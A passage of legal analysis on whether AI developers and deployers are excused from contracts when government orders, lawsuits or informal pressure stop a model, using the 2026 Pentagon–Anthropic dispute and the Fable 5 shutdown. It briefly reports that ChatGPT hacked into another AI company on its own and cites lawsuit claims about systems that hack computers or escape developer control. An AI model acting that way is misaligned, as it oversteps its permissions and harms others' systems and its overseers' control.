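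Anthropic challenged section 3252 before Lin in San Francisco's federal trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It challenged the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It has done much better in San Francisco. On 26 March Lin suspended the president's directive, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond. She also held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, not an open argument over contract terms. By then the government had conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

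The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade group that backed Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority found it enough that Anthropic was able and willing to restrict how its model worked, without requiring any hostile motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was targeting deliberate subversion through deception. The surviving designation restricts contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

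On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree, because it has overturned three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. In San Francisco, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold in August, waiting for the D.C. Circuit. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal against the August ruling too.

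### A contractor with a twelve-month commitment

Suppose a defence contractor signs a negotiated contract with Anthropic on 1 January 2026 and prepays $1.2 million for a year of access to Claude, or $100,000 a month. The commitment is take-or-pay, so the contractor owes the money whether or not it uses the service. Pentagon projects account for 70% of its use and civilian clients for the other 30%.

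For the first few weeks after 27 February, the contractor could have argued supervening illegality instead of frustration. Paying Anthropic is a commercial activity, so Hegseth's post, taken literally, forbade any payment due in those weeks, and section 264 would supply the basic assumption. The government later argued that the post had no legal effect by itself, but Lin treated it as a binding order. The illegality argument does little to help this contractor, which has already paid, but it would have helped one with an instalment due on 1 March.

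After Lin's injunction of 26 March, only the designation under the 2018 Act remained. The contractor could still pay and serve its civilian clients, but it had lost 70% of its use. Neither the Restatement nor the cases give a percentage at which frustration begins. Under *Lloyd*, the remaining 30% is probably too much for the contractor to claim frustration. It would be in a similar position to Murphy, who still had his repair shop and petrol pumps, or Hutton, who could still see the fleet. It would pay $1 million for the ten months from March and get about $300,000 worth of use.

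The contractor would have a stronger case if civilian work were only 5% of the total, because the neon sign case suggests that a small remnant of value does not defeat the claim. But the contractor would also have to show that Pentagon work was the basis of the deal for both sides. An ordinary contract for Claude is rather like the cab to Epsom, since the same model can draft a hospital's letters or debug a retailer's website. A contract for Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that Anthropic has offered through partner platforms, is much closer to the flat on Pall Mall. A sentence in the agreement stating that the customer is buying access to perform a named defence contract would help the claim a great deal.

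A developer can weaken the claim by loosening the contract's terms, as Murphy's landlords did. If Anthropic let the contractor spend its credits on any lawful work, or gave it another year to use them, the credits would keep much of their value. The contractor may also be able to move civilian work from another supplier to Claude.

The buyer also has to prove that the order stopped it from using the product, rather than just making it nervous. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude on work for the Food and Drug Administration. The partner was responding to a presidential directive, but the directive bound federal agencies and did not stop the partner from using Claude for other clients. A contractor that dropped Claude everywhere to please the Pentagon would have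 trouble blaming the designation for its lost civilian use.

The date on which a buyer committed also matters, because *Lloyd* gives weight to what the buyer could foresee. Newspapers were covering the dispute in January and February 2026. A contractor that committed on 1 January can reasonably claim surprise, but one that committed on 26 February, the day Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, has almost no basis for that claim.

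Section 265 discharges only remaining duties, so a contractor that has prepaid also needs a way to recover its money. Henry had sought the return of his £25 but dropped that claim on appeal. American law is more generous to the payer, since section 377 of the Restatement entitles a frustrated party to recover the benefit it has conferred on the other side. If the contractor succeeded, its starting claim would be for the $1 million covering March to December. Anthropic could ask to keep part of that sum for computing capacity it had reserved. It could also argue that the words "take-or-pay" or "non-refundable" had put the risk on the buyer, a strong argument against a company with its own lawyers.

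### If a court annuls the order after six months

Suppose a court annuls the designation at the end of August, six months after it began. The contractor's good-faith obedience to an order later found invalid should protect it for those six months, as it would protect a supplier. It is harder to say whether the contractor must resume the contract for the remaining four months.

If the contractor's purpose was never sufficiently frustrated, as seems likely with 30% civilian use, its legal position does not change. It has paid throughout, has lost about $420,000 worth of use over the six months, and can resume its Pentagon work in September if the Pentagon agrees. Lin's ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude, so an annulment may restore the contractor's right to use the model without restoring demand for it.

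If the frustration was only temporary, the contractor's duties would revive under section 269 unless resuming had become materially more burdensome. The contractor would recover $600,000 for March to August and would have to accept and pay for September to December. It might well resist, because by then it has probably rebuilt its Pentagon products around a rival model and signed a contract for it, so going back would mean paying for two. Trade associations told Lin that their members were having to re-engineer the products they sold to the government. Those costs are good evidence that resuming would be materially more burdensome, but a court may ask whether a shorter contract with the rival would have been enough.

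If the contract was discharged in March, an annulment in August does not revive it, and the contractor's claim is for the full $1 million. But California judges treat frustration as a reason to end a contract, and are reluctant to let a party use it to pause payments while keeping the benefit. In the Poway gym case, it counted against Fitness International that it had stayed in possession of the building. The contractor would therefore have to give up Claude promptly, including for its civilian clients, while nobody knew how long the order would last.

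Declaring the contract over early is dangerous. A contractor that had done so on 2 March, relying on Hegseth's post, would have seen a judge suspend the post 24 days later. If an arbitrator then decided that the narrower designation had left enough value in the contract, the contractor would be the party in breach. A contractor that kept using Claude for civilian work, objected in writing and asked for credit for the lost months would have preserved most of its bargaining position, but it would have weakened any claim that the contract had ended.

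A court could in theory impose a compromise. Section 272 of the Restatement allows relief "on such terms as justice requires", which might mean refunding 70% of the fees for the six months, or $420,000. That would resemble the reduced rent in the Hitz case, though the judge there relied on a force majeure clause. A buyer who wants that result should write it into the contract, with fees that fall in proportion to the use an order forbids and a right to terminate if the order lasts more than, say, 90 days.

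## When an order does not excuse: fault, partial orders and informal pressure

A contractor that lost the use of Claude for military work in 2026 had done nothing to provoke the Pentagon's designation, and the government had put the designation in writing. Anthropic's case for being excused in June was less clear, because officials blamed the company for the order, the order covered only foreigners, and the first demand to withdraw the models came by telephone. Each of these facts gives a customer an argument that the supplier should still pay. A customer can also argue that the supplier did too little to restore access to the model.

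The suspension clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms would defeat most of these arguments. The arguments matter more in negotiated contracts and in deployers' contracts with their own clients.

### Orders that the developer provoked

The official comment to section 2-615 of the UCC, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the statute, denies the excuse to a party whose own action "causes or colludes in inducing" the government's intervention. The rule is easiest to apply to collusion. For example, a developer that wants to retire an expensive model and quietly encourages an official to ban it cannot rely on the ban against its customers.

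"Causes" needs a narrower reading than its everyday one. Otherwise, every developer causes a ban on its model by building it, and no developer would ever have an excuse. The comment calls the offending conduct a breach of good faith, so it seems aimed at a party that behaved badly. Section 261 of the Restatement likewise requires that the party be without "fault".

Occidental, an American oil group, had agreed to sell Libyan crude to Nissho-Iwai, a Japanese trading company. In 1975 Libya stopped the group's exports during a dispute in which Occidental was withholding taxes and royalties. In *Nissho-Iwai v. Occidental Crude Sales* (1984), a federal appeals court applying California law upheld the finding that Occidental had to pay damages for the oil it failed to deliver. Even though a government had imposed the embargo, Occidental still had to show that the embargo was beyond its reasonable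 control.

If the evidence is unclear, the result may depend on who has to prove fault. In 1937 an explosion disabled the steamer *Kingswood* just before it was due to load a cargo in Australia, and nobody established the cause. The House of Lords held in *Joseph Constantine Steamship Line v Imperial Smelting* (1941) that the charterers had to prove the shipowners were at fault, which they could not do. American courts generally put the burden of proof on the party that wants to be excused.

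On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably not at fault in June 2026. A source close to the company told Axios that it had told the government several times about the planned launch and that nobody had objected. Anthropic says that the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute were among those who tested Fable 5's safeguards beforehand, for thousands of hours in total. It also says that when it later reproduced the findings in Amazon's report, every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. These accounts come from the company or a source close to it, but the officials who criticised it in the press accused it of recklessness and a "lack of seriousness", not of breaking a law.

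One of those officials' complaints is more serious. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". California's test is whether prudence, diligence and care could have prevented the interference, and on this account they could have. But the officials were demanding an outage, so if Anthropic had taken Fable 5 down at 1pm, its customers would have lost the model a few hours earlier. They would have been better off only if a quick repair had satisfied the government, and the repair that eventually did so took about two weeks.

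Amazon's cloud customers could argue that its researchers' report caused the order. But the comment is aimed at bad faith, and an honest report of a security risk is not bad faith.

The suit that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 raises the question of fault more sharply. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets a court forbid unlawful business practices. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post based partly on the complaint, lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: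 building AI that improves itself, pursuing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. No court had ruled by 13 November.

Customers of existing models might lose nothing from an order that covers only new ones. But suppose a judge also made OpenAI withdraw a model that a hospital was using, and the hospital sued OpenAI under a contract with no suspension clause. The hospital would have a simple case, because the law excuses only a party without fault, and the court issued the order because it found that OpenAI had acted unlawfully.

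OpenAI could reply that the order might be preliminary. A judge who grants a preliminary injunction decides only that the plaintiffs will probably win, so no court would decide whether OpenAI was at fault until a trial, perhaps years after the hospital had to find another supplier.

Even a final defeat would not always show fault. The claim that building a self-improving system is an unlawful business practice is new, and a developer that lost on it would have broken a rule that no court had announced when it acted. Laws against breaking into computers, by contrast, are decades old, and Swenson notes that OpenAI's ChatGPT hacked into another AI company on its own in July. An order based on such incidents would be much more like the case of Occidental's unpaid taxes.

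The date of the contract also matters, because under the UCC comment a seller has no excuse if the event was "sufficiently foreshadowed" at signing to count as an ordinary business risk. A developer that signs a contract with a hospital in December 2026, with the suit pending and its own executives on record about the dangers, can hardly argue that an injunction was unforeseeable.

Under Anthropic's standard terms, fault would matter less because the suspension clause depends only on whether the company reasonably believes that the law prohibits supply, not on why the law prohibits it. A customer could turn to clause D.1, in which each party promises to comply with the laws that apply to it. An injunction against unlawful conduct would be good evidence that Anthropic had broken that promise, and the breach would be separate from the outage. But the terms exclude all liability for losses that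 a suspension causes, with no exception for suspensions that the company brought on itself.

Section 1668 of California's Civil Code might let a customer overcome the exclusion. It bars contracts from exempting a party from responsibility for its own violation of law, "whether willful or negligent". But the state's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that parties may still cap damages for a pure breach of contract, so the customer would have to show that the developer broke a duty independent of the contract. A hospital could do that if the model had attacked its network, but probably not if the hospital had only lost a useful tool.

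A developer's fault does not stop an innocent customer from treating the contract as over. In *F.C. Shepherd v Jerrom* (1986), an apprentice plumber who had gone to youth custody for his part in a fight argued that frustration could not have ended his apprenticeship because his own crime was the cause. The English Court of Appeal held that the rule against relying on one's own fault did not prevent his employer from relying on frustration. Similarly, a deployer could use a long shutdown to leave its contract even if the developer could not use the same shutdown to avoid paying damages.

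### Orders that cover only some users

Lutnick's letter of 12 June forbade Anthropic to give foreigners access without a licence. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes the point that an American customer would begin with, that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic would defend the general shutdown in four steps:

1. After 5:21pm, giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 would have broken the law.
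2. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell, in real time, which users were foreigners.
3. If it had kept serving anyone, it would therefore have served some foreigners illegally.
4. So the order prevented it from serving everyone.

The customer can concede that the letter was a government order and still deny that it made serving Americans impracticable. A 1989 ruling described by Sarosdy (1993), in *May Acid Rain Legislation Excuse Performance Obligations Under Coal Contracts?*, treats these as separate questions.

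The second step of Anthropic's defence is the most vulnerable. Anthropic did not know its users' nationality because it had never needed to ask, and Lutnick did not prevent it from finding out. This hardly matters on the evening of 12 June, since nobody can build a nationality check for what Anthropic called "hundreds of millions of people" in a few hours, but it matters more on 20 June and more still on 30 June. Clause D.2 of Anthropic's terms already obliges customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity, at least for enforcing its usage policy. A defence contractor that hires only citizens for a project could have certified that in a day. If two weeks were enough to train and test a new classifier, they may also have been enough to verify some users' nationality.

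Anthropic has good replies. Because the letter threatened criminal penalties, the company could fairly demand near certainty, which a customer's certificate might not provide. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that foreign employees and contractors could reach the models indirectly, through internal tools, automated agents or any system that routes data to them. An American firm might know who works for it but not who can reach the models through every program it runs. Anthropic could also argue that it used the two weeks well by persuading the government to lift the controls, which brought the model back for everybody. A reply based on anti-discrimination law would be weaker, because California's Unruh Civil Rights Act forbids businesses to discriminate by citizenship but exempts immigration checks that federal law requires.

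Without a suspension clause, a tribunal would probably excuse Anthropic's non-performance towards all its customers for the first several days. After that, a customer would have a respectable claim if it had offered proof that all its users were American and received no answer, but a poor one if it had offered no proof.

The words "to Customer" in Anthropic's suspension clause would leave a gap only for customers such as an American citizen working alone with no foreign end users. Against them, Anthropic could rely on the clause's cost ground, which would probably be enough. It could also argue that "there is a risk to or attack on any of the Services", since a jailbreak is a kind of attack. But that would be a strange argument for Anthropic to make, because it insisted throughout the dispute that this jailbreak was trivial.

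It is harder for a supplier to be excused when an order leaves it able to serve some of its customers and it has to choose among them. In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), Maritime had chartered a trawler, the *St Cuthbert*, from Ocean Trawlers. Canadian law required a licence to fish with the type of net the ship carried. Maritime operated five such ships and applied for five licences, but the minister granted only three and asked Maritime to name the ships. It named three others and refused to go on paying for the *St Cuthbert*. The Privy Council, then Canada's final court of appeal, made it pay because Maritime's own choice had left the *St Cuthbert* without a licence.

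Half a century later the English Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to a supplier in *The Super Servant Two* (1990). Wijsmuller had agreed to carry a drilling rig from Japan to Europe on either of two special barges, *Super Servant One* or *Super Servant Two*. It planned to use the second and committed the first to other customers. Then the second sank, and Wijsmuller could not honour every contract with one barge. The court still refused to treat the rig contract as frustrated, because Wijsmuller could have used the surviving barge for the rig and chose not to, and it did not matter that the choice was sensible. The force majeure clause could still protect Wijsmuller if its own negligence had not caused the sinking.

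The English rule is harsh on a supplier with many customers. If a licence let a developer serve only half of them, the rule would seem to put it in breach towards the other half, however fairly it chose. The rule would rarely have hurt Anthropic in June, since most customers with Irish-law contracts were foreigners covered by the order. It would hurt a developer that, like Maritime, received a limited number of permissions and could decide who got them. Such a developer needs a contract clause that covers this situation.

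American law on sales of goods is more lenient to sellers. Under section 2-615(b), a seller that can perform only in part is excused for the shortfall if it allocates what it has among its customers in any fair and reasonable way. The section may apply to AI services only by analogy, but a California arbitrator would be more likely to follow it than *The Super Servant Two*.

Suppose a licence lets a developer run a model for 60 million requests a day. Its business customers normally send 80 million, and its own chatbot app generates another 20 million. If the developer counts its app as one more customer, everyone gets 60% of their normal volume, and the businesses receive 48 million requests. If it leaves the app out, the businesses get all 60 million, or 75% of normal. The section allows a seller to count its own needs for further manufacture, and the developer would say that an app built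 on the model qualifies. A deployer whose product competes with the app would object, with some justification, that the developer was cutting a rival's supply to serve its own product.

The UCC comment also says that when prices have risen, a seller in doubt should favour contract customers over occasional buyers and divide supply evenly among the contract customers, whatever price each pays. For an AI service, this suggests putting customers with committed contracts ahead of those who pay per request. A developer that rationed by price, or served its biggest accounts first, would risk losing its excuse.

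A supplier can also ask a court to divide a limited supply among its customers. In September 1975 Westinghouse announced that it could not meet its commitments to supply uranium to several electric utilities. Some of them sued, and Westinghouse then asked a court to decide what share of its stockpile each should get, according to Hurst in *Freedom of Contract in an Unstable Economy*. Uranium can be stored until a court rules, but customers who have lost a model they use every day may not be able to wait that long.

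### Giving way before there is an order

If Anthropic had obeyed the 1pm call on 12 June, it would have taken its models down without having received an order. Its customers could have argued that the pause was voluntary, but two American appeal decisions suggest they might have lost.

In the mid-1960s Eastern Air Lines ordered about a hundred jets from Douglas Aircraft, which later became part of McDonnell Douglas. As the Vietnam War escalated, officials pressed Douglas and its suppliers to put military orders first, mostly through informal requests rather than formal priority orders. Some 90 of Eastern's jets arrived late, by about 80 days on average, and a jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million.

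In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the federal appeals court in New Orleans overturned the award and ordered a new trial. The contracts excused delays due to government priorities, and the court refused to limit those words to formal orders. The government had deliberately relied on voluntary cooperation, and a manufacturer that cooperated should not be worse off than one that refused to act until formally ordered. The court also held that a party can rely on an event named in its excuse clause even if it foresaw the event.

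*Harriscom Svenska v. Harris Corp.* (1993) is closer to the AI cases because it concerned exports. Harris, an American manufacturer, sold radio equipment to a Swedish distributor that resold it in Iran. In 1985 customs officers held up a shipment of radios that officials regarded as military equipment. After negotiating with the government, Harris agreed to withdraw from further sales to Iran, and the distributor sued over the spare parts it never received. It argued that no order had forbidden the sales and that Harris had given them up voluntarily. The Second Circuit ruled for Harris because the government had the power to block the sales and had made clear that it meant to, which left the company no real choice.

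If Anthropic had given in at 1pm, it would have pointed to both cases. Officials had spent hours asking it to withdraw the model, had set a deadline and had cited a national security threat. The order that arrived later that afternoon would show that the threat was real. Anthropic's clause on "circumstances beyond its reasonable control" is broad enough to cover that pressure.

Its customers would reply that the government's power in *Harriscom* was clear, whereas lawyers still doubt whether the export rules allowed Lutnick's order. Perhaps a company should resist a threat to do something unlawful. They would also distinguish *Eastern*, where a federal statute, the Defense Production Act, backed the informal requests and the contract expressly mentioned government priorities. A telephone call is also poor evidence. According to Anthropic's source, the caller gave no details of the threat.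 A developer that switches off a product because of a call should record who called, what they demanded and what consequences they threatened, and ask for a letter.

The first of these replies is the strongest, but I doubt that it would succeed.

A company with 90 minutes to decide has no time to test the government's legal theory. The UCC comment protects a seller that obeys an order it believes in good faith to be valid, and it would be odd if that protection applied at 5:21pm but not at 1pm.

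The threat must still be credible for the particular company. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats, because none reached the level of Mythos. A developer that withdrew a much weaker model that weekend out of general nervousness could not have pointed to any threat. By July the position had changed for the strongest developers. Kessler had told Congress about the tools his bureau could use, and a person familiar with the letter had predicted that "companies will not screw with the White House". When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it could plausibly have said that refusing would have brought it a similar letter.

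Pressure from a lawsuit is a weaker ground for excuse, because the plaintiff needs a court order to enforce its demand. On 28 September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI then paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards, a company spokesperson told Reuters, according to Bot Mutiny. The motion was still pending in mid-November. If OpenAI had promised a customer a new model by December, *Harriscom* would probably not excuse the delay, because Florida could not impose the restriction without the court and OpenAI was free to keep training while it contested the motion.

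Settlements fall in between. Harris kept its excuse even though it had agreed to the restriction, which is encouraging for a developer that makes binding commitments to the European Commission to avoid a withdrawal order. But if the developer offers more than the regulator asked for, the excess is its own choice. Waiting for a formal order also remains safer than acting on a warning.

### How hard the parties must try

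A seller can normally obey a shutdown order and leave the litigation to others, because the UCC excuses good-faith compliance even with an invalid order. Negotiation was a reasonable choice in June, since litigation would not have helped much. The June shutdown ended after 19 days, while in the Pentagon dispute Judge Lin's injunction came 27 days after Hegseth's post.

The UCC comment's test is a good-faith belief that the order is valid, so a developer should be careful about what it says in public. In June Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and criticised the process, but it also wrote that it was complying with the government's "legal directive". A developer that told the press an order was plainly illegal, and then relied on it as a defence against its customers, could expect to be cross-examined about whether it believed the order was valid.

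It is harder to say whether a developer must add safeguards to get the order lifted. Many regulations give a company several ways to comply, which lets the other side argue that the company's choice caused its failure to perform. Sarosdy describes American power stations that had to cut their sulphur emissions by 1995. A utility with a long-term contract for high-sulphur coal could install scrubbers, buy emission allowances from another utility or stop burning the coal. If it stopped, the coal supplier would argue that the law had not required it to. Courts had also been hostile to buyers whose real problem was that the market price had fallen.

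A regulator might tell a developer to add a filter or withdraw a model. If the filter takes two weeks to build, the developer should build it and has a good excuse for those two weeks. If the filter would cost $2 million a year and the model brings in $1.5 million, withdrawing the model may make business sense, but a clause that excuses only what an order "prevents" is unlikely to cover the withdrawal. Anthropic's terms require reasonable efforts to resume service after the cause of a suspension "is cured", which is not quite a promise to cure it.

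A deployer whose model has been shut down might offer its client a different one. The UK Supreme Court considered a similar offer in *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024). MUR, a Dutch shipowner, had agreed to carry bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which had to pay in US dollars. In April 2018 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on RTI's parent group. MUR stopped providing ships because it expected the sanctions to delay dollar payments. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any conversion costs.

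The force majeure clause covered only events that the affected party could not overcome by "reasonable endeavours". The arbitrators thought that MUR should have accepted the euros, and a majority of the Court of Appeal agreed, since MUR would have lost nothing by accepting them. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that reasonable endeavours are efforts to perform the contract as written. MUR had a right to dollars, and a party does not have to give up a contractual right and accept something else unless the clause clearly says so. A rule that depended on how good the substitute was would leave businesses unsure, in the middle of a crisis, whether they had to accept it.

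If an English-law contract promises "Fable 5", the client does not have to accept Opus 4.8, and the deployer can still plead force majeure if the client refuses it. The deployer does not have to offer Opus 4.8 either, as in the Phillips auction case. If the contract promises a working tool, a version that runs on Opus 4.8 may be the promised performance, in which case the client has to accept it.

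The American rule for goods is less strict about payment. Under section 2-614 of the UCC, if regulation blocks the agreed way of paying, the buyer can offer a commercially equivalent one, which resembles RTI's offer of euros. The section also requires both sides to accept a reasonable substitute when the agreed manner of delivery fails, but it does not make a buyer accept different goods. By analogy, a customer might have to take Fable 5 through Google's cloud if an order closed Amazon's, but would not have to take Opus 4.8.

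A client that is entitled to refuse a substitute can still recover less in damages for doing so. The law firm whose contract-review tool was down for 18 days spent $9,000 on temporary reviewers and saved $6,000 in fees, so it lost $3,000. Suppose the deployer had no excuse but had offered an Opus 4.8 version at the usual price, which would have needed $500 of extra checking. The firm could refuse the offer, but accepting it would have avoided all but $500 of the loss, so a court would probably award only $500.

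### Six stoppages compared

The results below assume a contract without a suspension clause, whose force majeure clause covers government action and events beyond the supplier's reasonable control.

| Stoppage | Example | Is the supplier likely to be excused? |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory ban on a kind of system | The EU's December 2026 ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content | Yes, if it signed before the ban was in prospect. Probably not if it signed afterwards. |
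| Order to one developer to withdraw a model, without proven wrongdoing | A withdrawal that the European Commission requires under Article 93 | Yes, while the order lasts, if the developer tries reasonably to satisfy the regulator. |
| Partial order, followed by a complete shutdown | Fable 5 in June 2026 | Yes towards the users the order covers. Yes towards other users at first, and less surely once the developer could have told them apart. |
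| Court order based on the developer's own violation of law | An injunction like the one the nonprofits seek | Probably not if the developer broke a clear, existing rule. Uncertain if the rule was new. |
| Withdrawal under a credible official threat | Anthropic, if it had obeyed the 1pm call on 12 June | Probably, if it can prove the threat and the government had the power to carry it out. |
| Voluntary pause without an official threat | A developer that withdraws a model because its own tests worry it | No. |

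## Who pays along the chain from developer to end customer

One company's excuse does not automatically pass to the next, so a deployer may owe its customers a working product under one contract while the developer owes the deployer nothing under another. Quinn Emanuel's *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout* (2026) warns builders of AI data centres about the same problem. In his Terms.Law broadcast, Tokmakov told deployers in this position that they are "personally holding the gap between those two documents."

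The gap cost deployers little in June 2026 because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Forrester's research note *Total Recall* concludes that most large companies had not yet built the models into their products. According to Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 withdrawal highlights geopolitical risk*, few law firms were using Fable 5 in live work, and most legal AI products ran on Claude Sonnet, GPT or Gemini models. A ban on one of those models would have cost deployers far more.

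### When a supplier's failure excuses the next seller

In the leading American case, a middleman called Dunbar Molasses agreed in December 1927 to sell Canadian Industrial Alcohol about 1.5 million gallons of molasses from the National Sugar Refinery in Yonkers, New York, with deliveries to begin the following April. While the contract was in force, the refinery produced only 485,848 gallons, well below its capacity, and allotted 344,083 to Dunbar. The company delivered its full allotment, less than a quarter of what it had promised, and argued that the refinery's lower output had reduced Dunbar's obligation.

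Dunbar lost in New York's highest court. Cardozo (1932), in *Canadian Industrial Alcohol Co. v. Dunbar Molasses Co.*, wrote that the outcome depended on what both sides had taken for granted. He was willing to assume that Dunbar would have had an excuse if the refinery had been destroyed, or if war or a failed sugar crop had cut its output. But no buyer would expect its contract to lapse "whenever the refiner chose to diminish his production". Dunbar had no contract obliging the refinery to supply it, and nothing showed that it had tried to get one or had warned the buyer that it had none. Cardozo thought that if the buyer had known, it would probably have dealt with the refinery directly.

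A government ban on a model is more like the destruction of a refinery than a refiner's decision to produce less, so the case probably helps a deployer whose contract names the banned model. It hurts a deployer whose developer retires or voluntarily pauses a model.

Cardozo also held that a middleman must still fulfill its contract if a mill cuts output "because times turn out to be hard and labor charges high". So if Anthropic used its right to suspend a model over rising costs, it would owe its deployers nothing, but they would owe their customers damages.

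The June shutdown was partly compelled and partly chosen. Lutnick's letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, so the client of an all-American deployer could argue that Anthropic, like the refinery, had decided to supply less. The deployer would respond with Anthropic's own defence about nationality checks, which would weaken as the weeks passed.

A firm contract with the refinery would have got Dunbar its molasses, but no contract could have made Anthropic supply Fable 5 to foreigners in defiance of the Commerce Secretary. This difference weakens an argument the client could also make, that a deployer on standard terms resembles Dunbar because its source has promised it nothing.

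The official comment to section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code cites the molasses case. Under the comment, a seller whose source fails is excused if the contract made that source exclusive or the circumstances show that both sides assumed the seller would use it. The seller must also have taken "all due measures" to assure itself that the source would not fail.

The comment adds that a seller can claim the excuse only if it turns over to the buyer the seller's rights against the failed source, as far as they relate to the buyer's contract. This condition, which Cardozo had no reason to consider, keeps the seller from escaping liability while also collecting damages. If a court applied the comment to AI services by analogy, a deployer on Anthropic's standard terms would have almost no rights to turn over. A deployer that had negotiated a payment of $5,000 for each day without the model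 would have to pass on its customers' share of that money.

A deployer also has to show that its customer knew about the source. In 1918 the English Court of Appeal held a seller of Finnish birch timber to its contract after the First World War had stopped shipments. The buyer did not know that the seller imported its timber direct from Finland instead of keeping a stock in England. Many end customers likewise don't know which model is inside the product they buy. Forrester advises companies to ask software suppliers for a list of the AI models they use. A list that names only Fable 5 would also give the supplier evidence that both sides were relying on that model.

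### A named model or a working tool

The comment's excuse fails if the contract leaves the seller free to use other sources. *Sales and Leases Outline (First Edition)*, a legal study guide, illustrates this with the facts of *Gulf Power v. Coalsales II*. A coal distributor claimed an excuse when the mine named in its contract as the "primary source" shut down. The distributor probably had no excuse, because "primary" does not mean "sole" and it had already delivered coal from at least eight other sources. Quinn Emanuel describes a similar dispute over electricity that J.P. Morgan Ventures had bought from wind farm owners in Texas. The owners still had to deliver when their turbines could not generate, because they had promised power from the state's grid and could have bought it from others.

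A deployer whose software already sends requests to several models is in much the same position as the coal distributor. Legal IT Insider lists Harvey, Legora, Definely and iManage among the legal technology companies that emphasise their flexibility about models. That flexibility makes it harder to argue that losing one model excuses a failure to perform a contract.

Suppose two deployers sell the same contract-review tool for $10,000 a day. One promises "access to Claude Fable 5 for contract review", and the other promises "software that flags unusual clauses". If a government bans Fable 5 for 19 days, the deployer that named the model has a good excuse for not providing it, but it cannot charge for those days, and its customers do not have to accept a replacement. The deployer that promised a function has to find another model or pay damages. If it switches within two days, it can charge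 for the other 17 and keep $170,000 of revenue that its rival loses. Promising a function is therefore better than naming the model for a deployer that can switch, but worse for one that cannot.

A contract can also name the current model and let the deployer replace it with a comparable one. Customers should check whether the contract requires replacement or only permits it, because a deployer with the option can wait for a shutdown and then either supply a substitute or claim an excuse, whichever is cheaper. The customer would reply that a deployer allowed to use another model was never prevented from performing. That is a good argument, but an express duty to replace the model would protect the customer better.

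A deployer that wants a client's refusal of a substitute to reduce the damages it owes should also offer the substitute promptly and at the original price. In June 1928 Dunbar offered its buyer 400,000 gallons of molasses from another refinery at 6.5 cents a gallon, when the contract price was 4.75 cents. The offer lapsed within days. Cardozo held that the buyer had no duty to accept it while the original contract was still open. In October, after the buyer had given up on the contract, Dunbar offered more molasses at 7.25 cents, slightly below the market price. Cardozo held that the buyer did not have to trust a seller that had already let it down.

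### Matching clauses

The usual solution to the gap is to give the deployer the same protection against its customers that the developer has against the deployer. Terms.Law recommends copying the developer's language on legal interruptions, substitution rights and limits on outages into the customer contract, "so that whatever is excused above you is excused below you." The simplest version lets the deployer suspend its product without liability whenever a legal order stops the model it runs on.

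Saying this expressly matters because the alternatives are unreliable. Baker Donelson, an American law firm, writes in *Artificial Intelligence as a Litigation Multiplier* that disputes over resold or embedded AI turn partly on whether the parties allocated responsibility for upstream failures or just took it for granted. According to Squire Patton Boggs, English law does not by default protect a party from liability for events beyond its control, except through the narrow doctrine of frustration.

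Copying the suspension clause alone does not fully protect the deployer. Suppose the deployer's customers may leave after a ten-day outage, but the deployer may leave the developer only after 30 days. In a 19-day outage, every customer could leave on day 11. The model would return before the deployer could leave, and the deployer would owe the developer $1,000 a day for the rest of the year for a model it no longer needed.

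A deployer that copies the developer's liability cap into its customer contracts also gets less protection than the developer does. If the deployer pays the developer $1,000 a day, a cap of 12 months' fees limits the developer's liability to $365,000. If the deployer charges its customers $10,000 a day, the same cap limits its own liability to $3.65 million. An exclusion of lost profits and the cost of substitutes, like the one in Anthropic's terms, would protect the deployer better.

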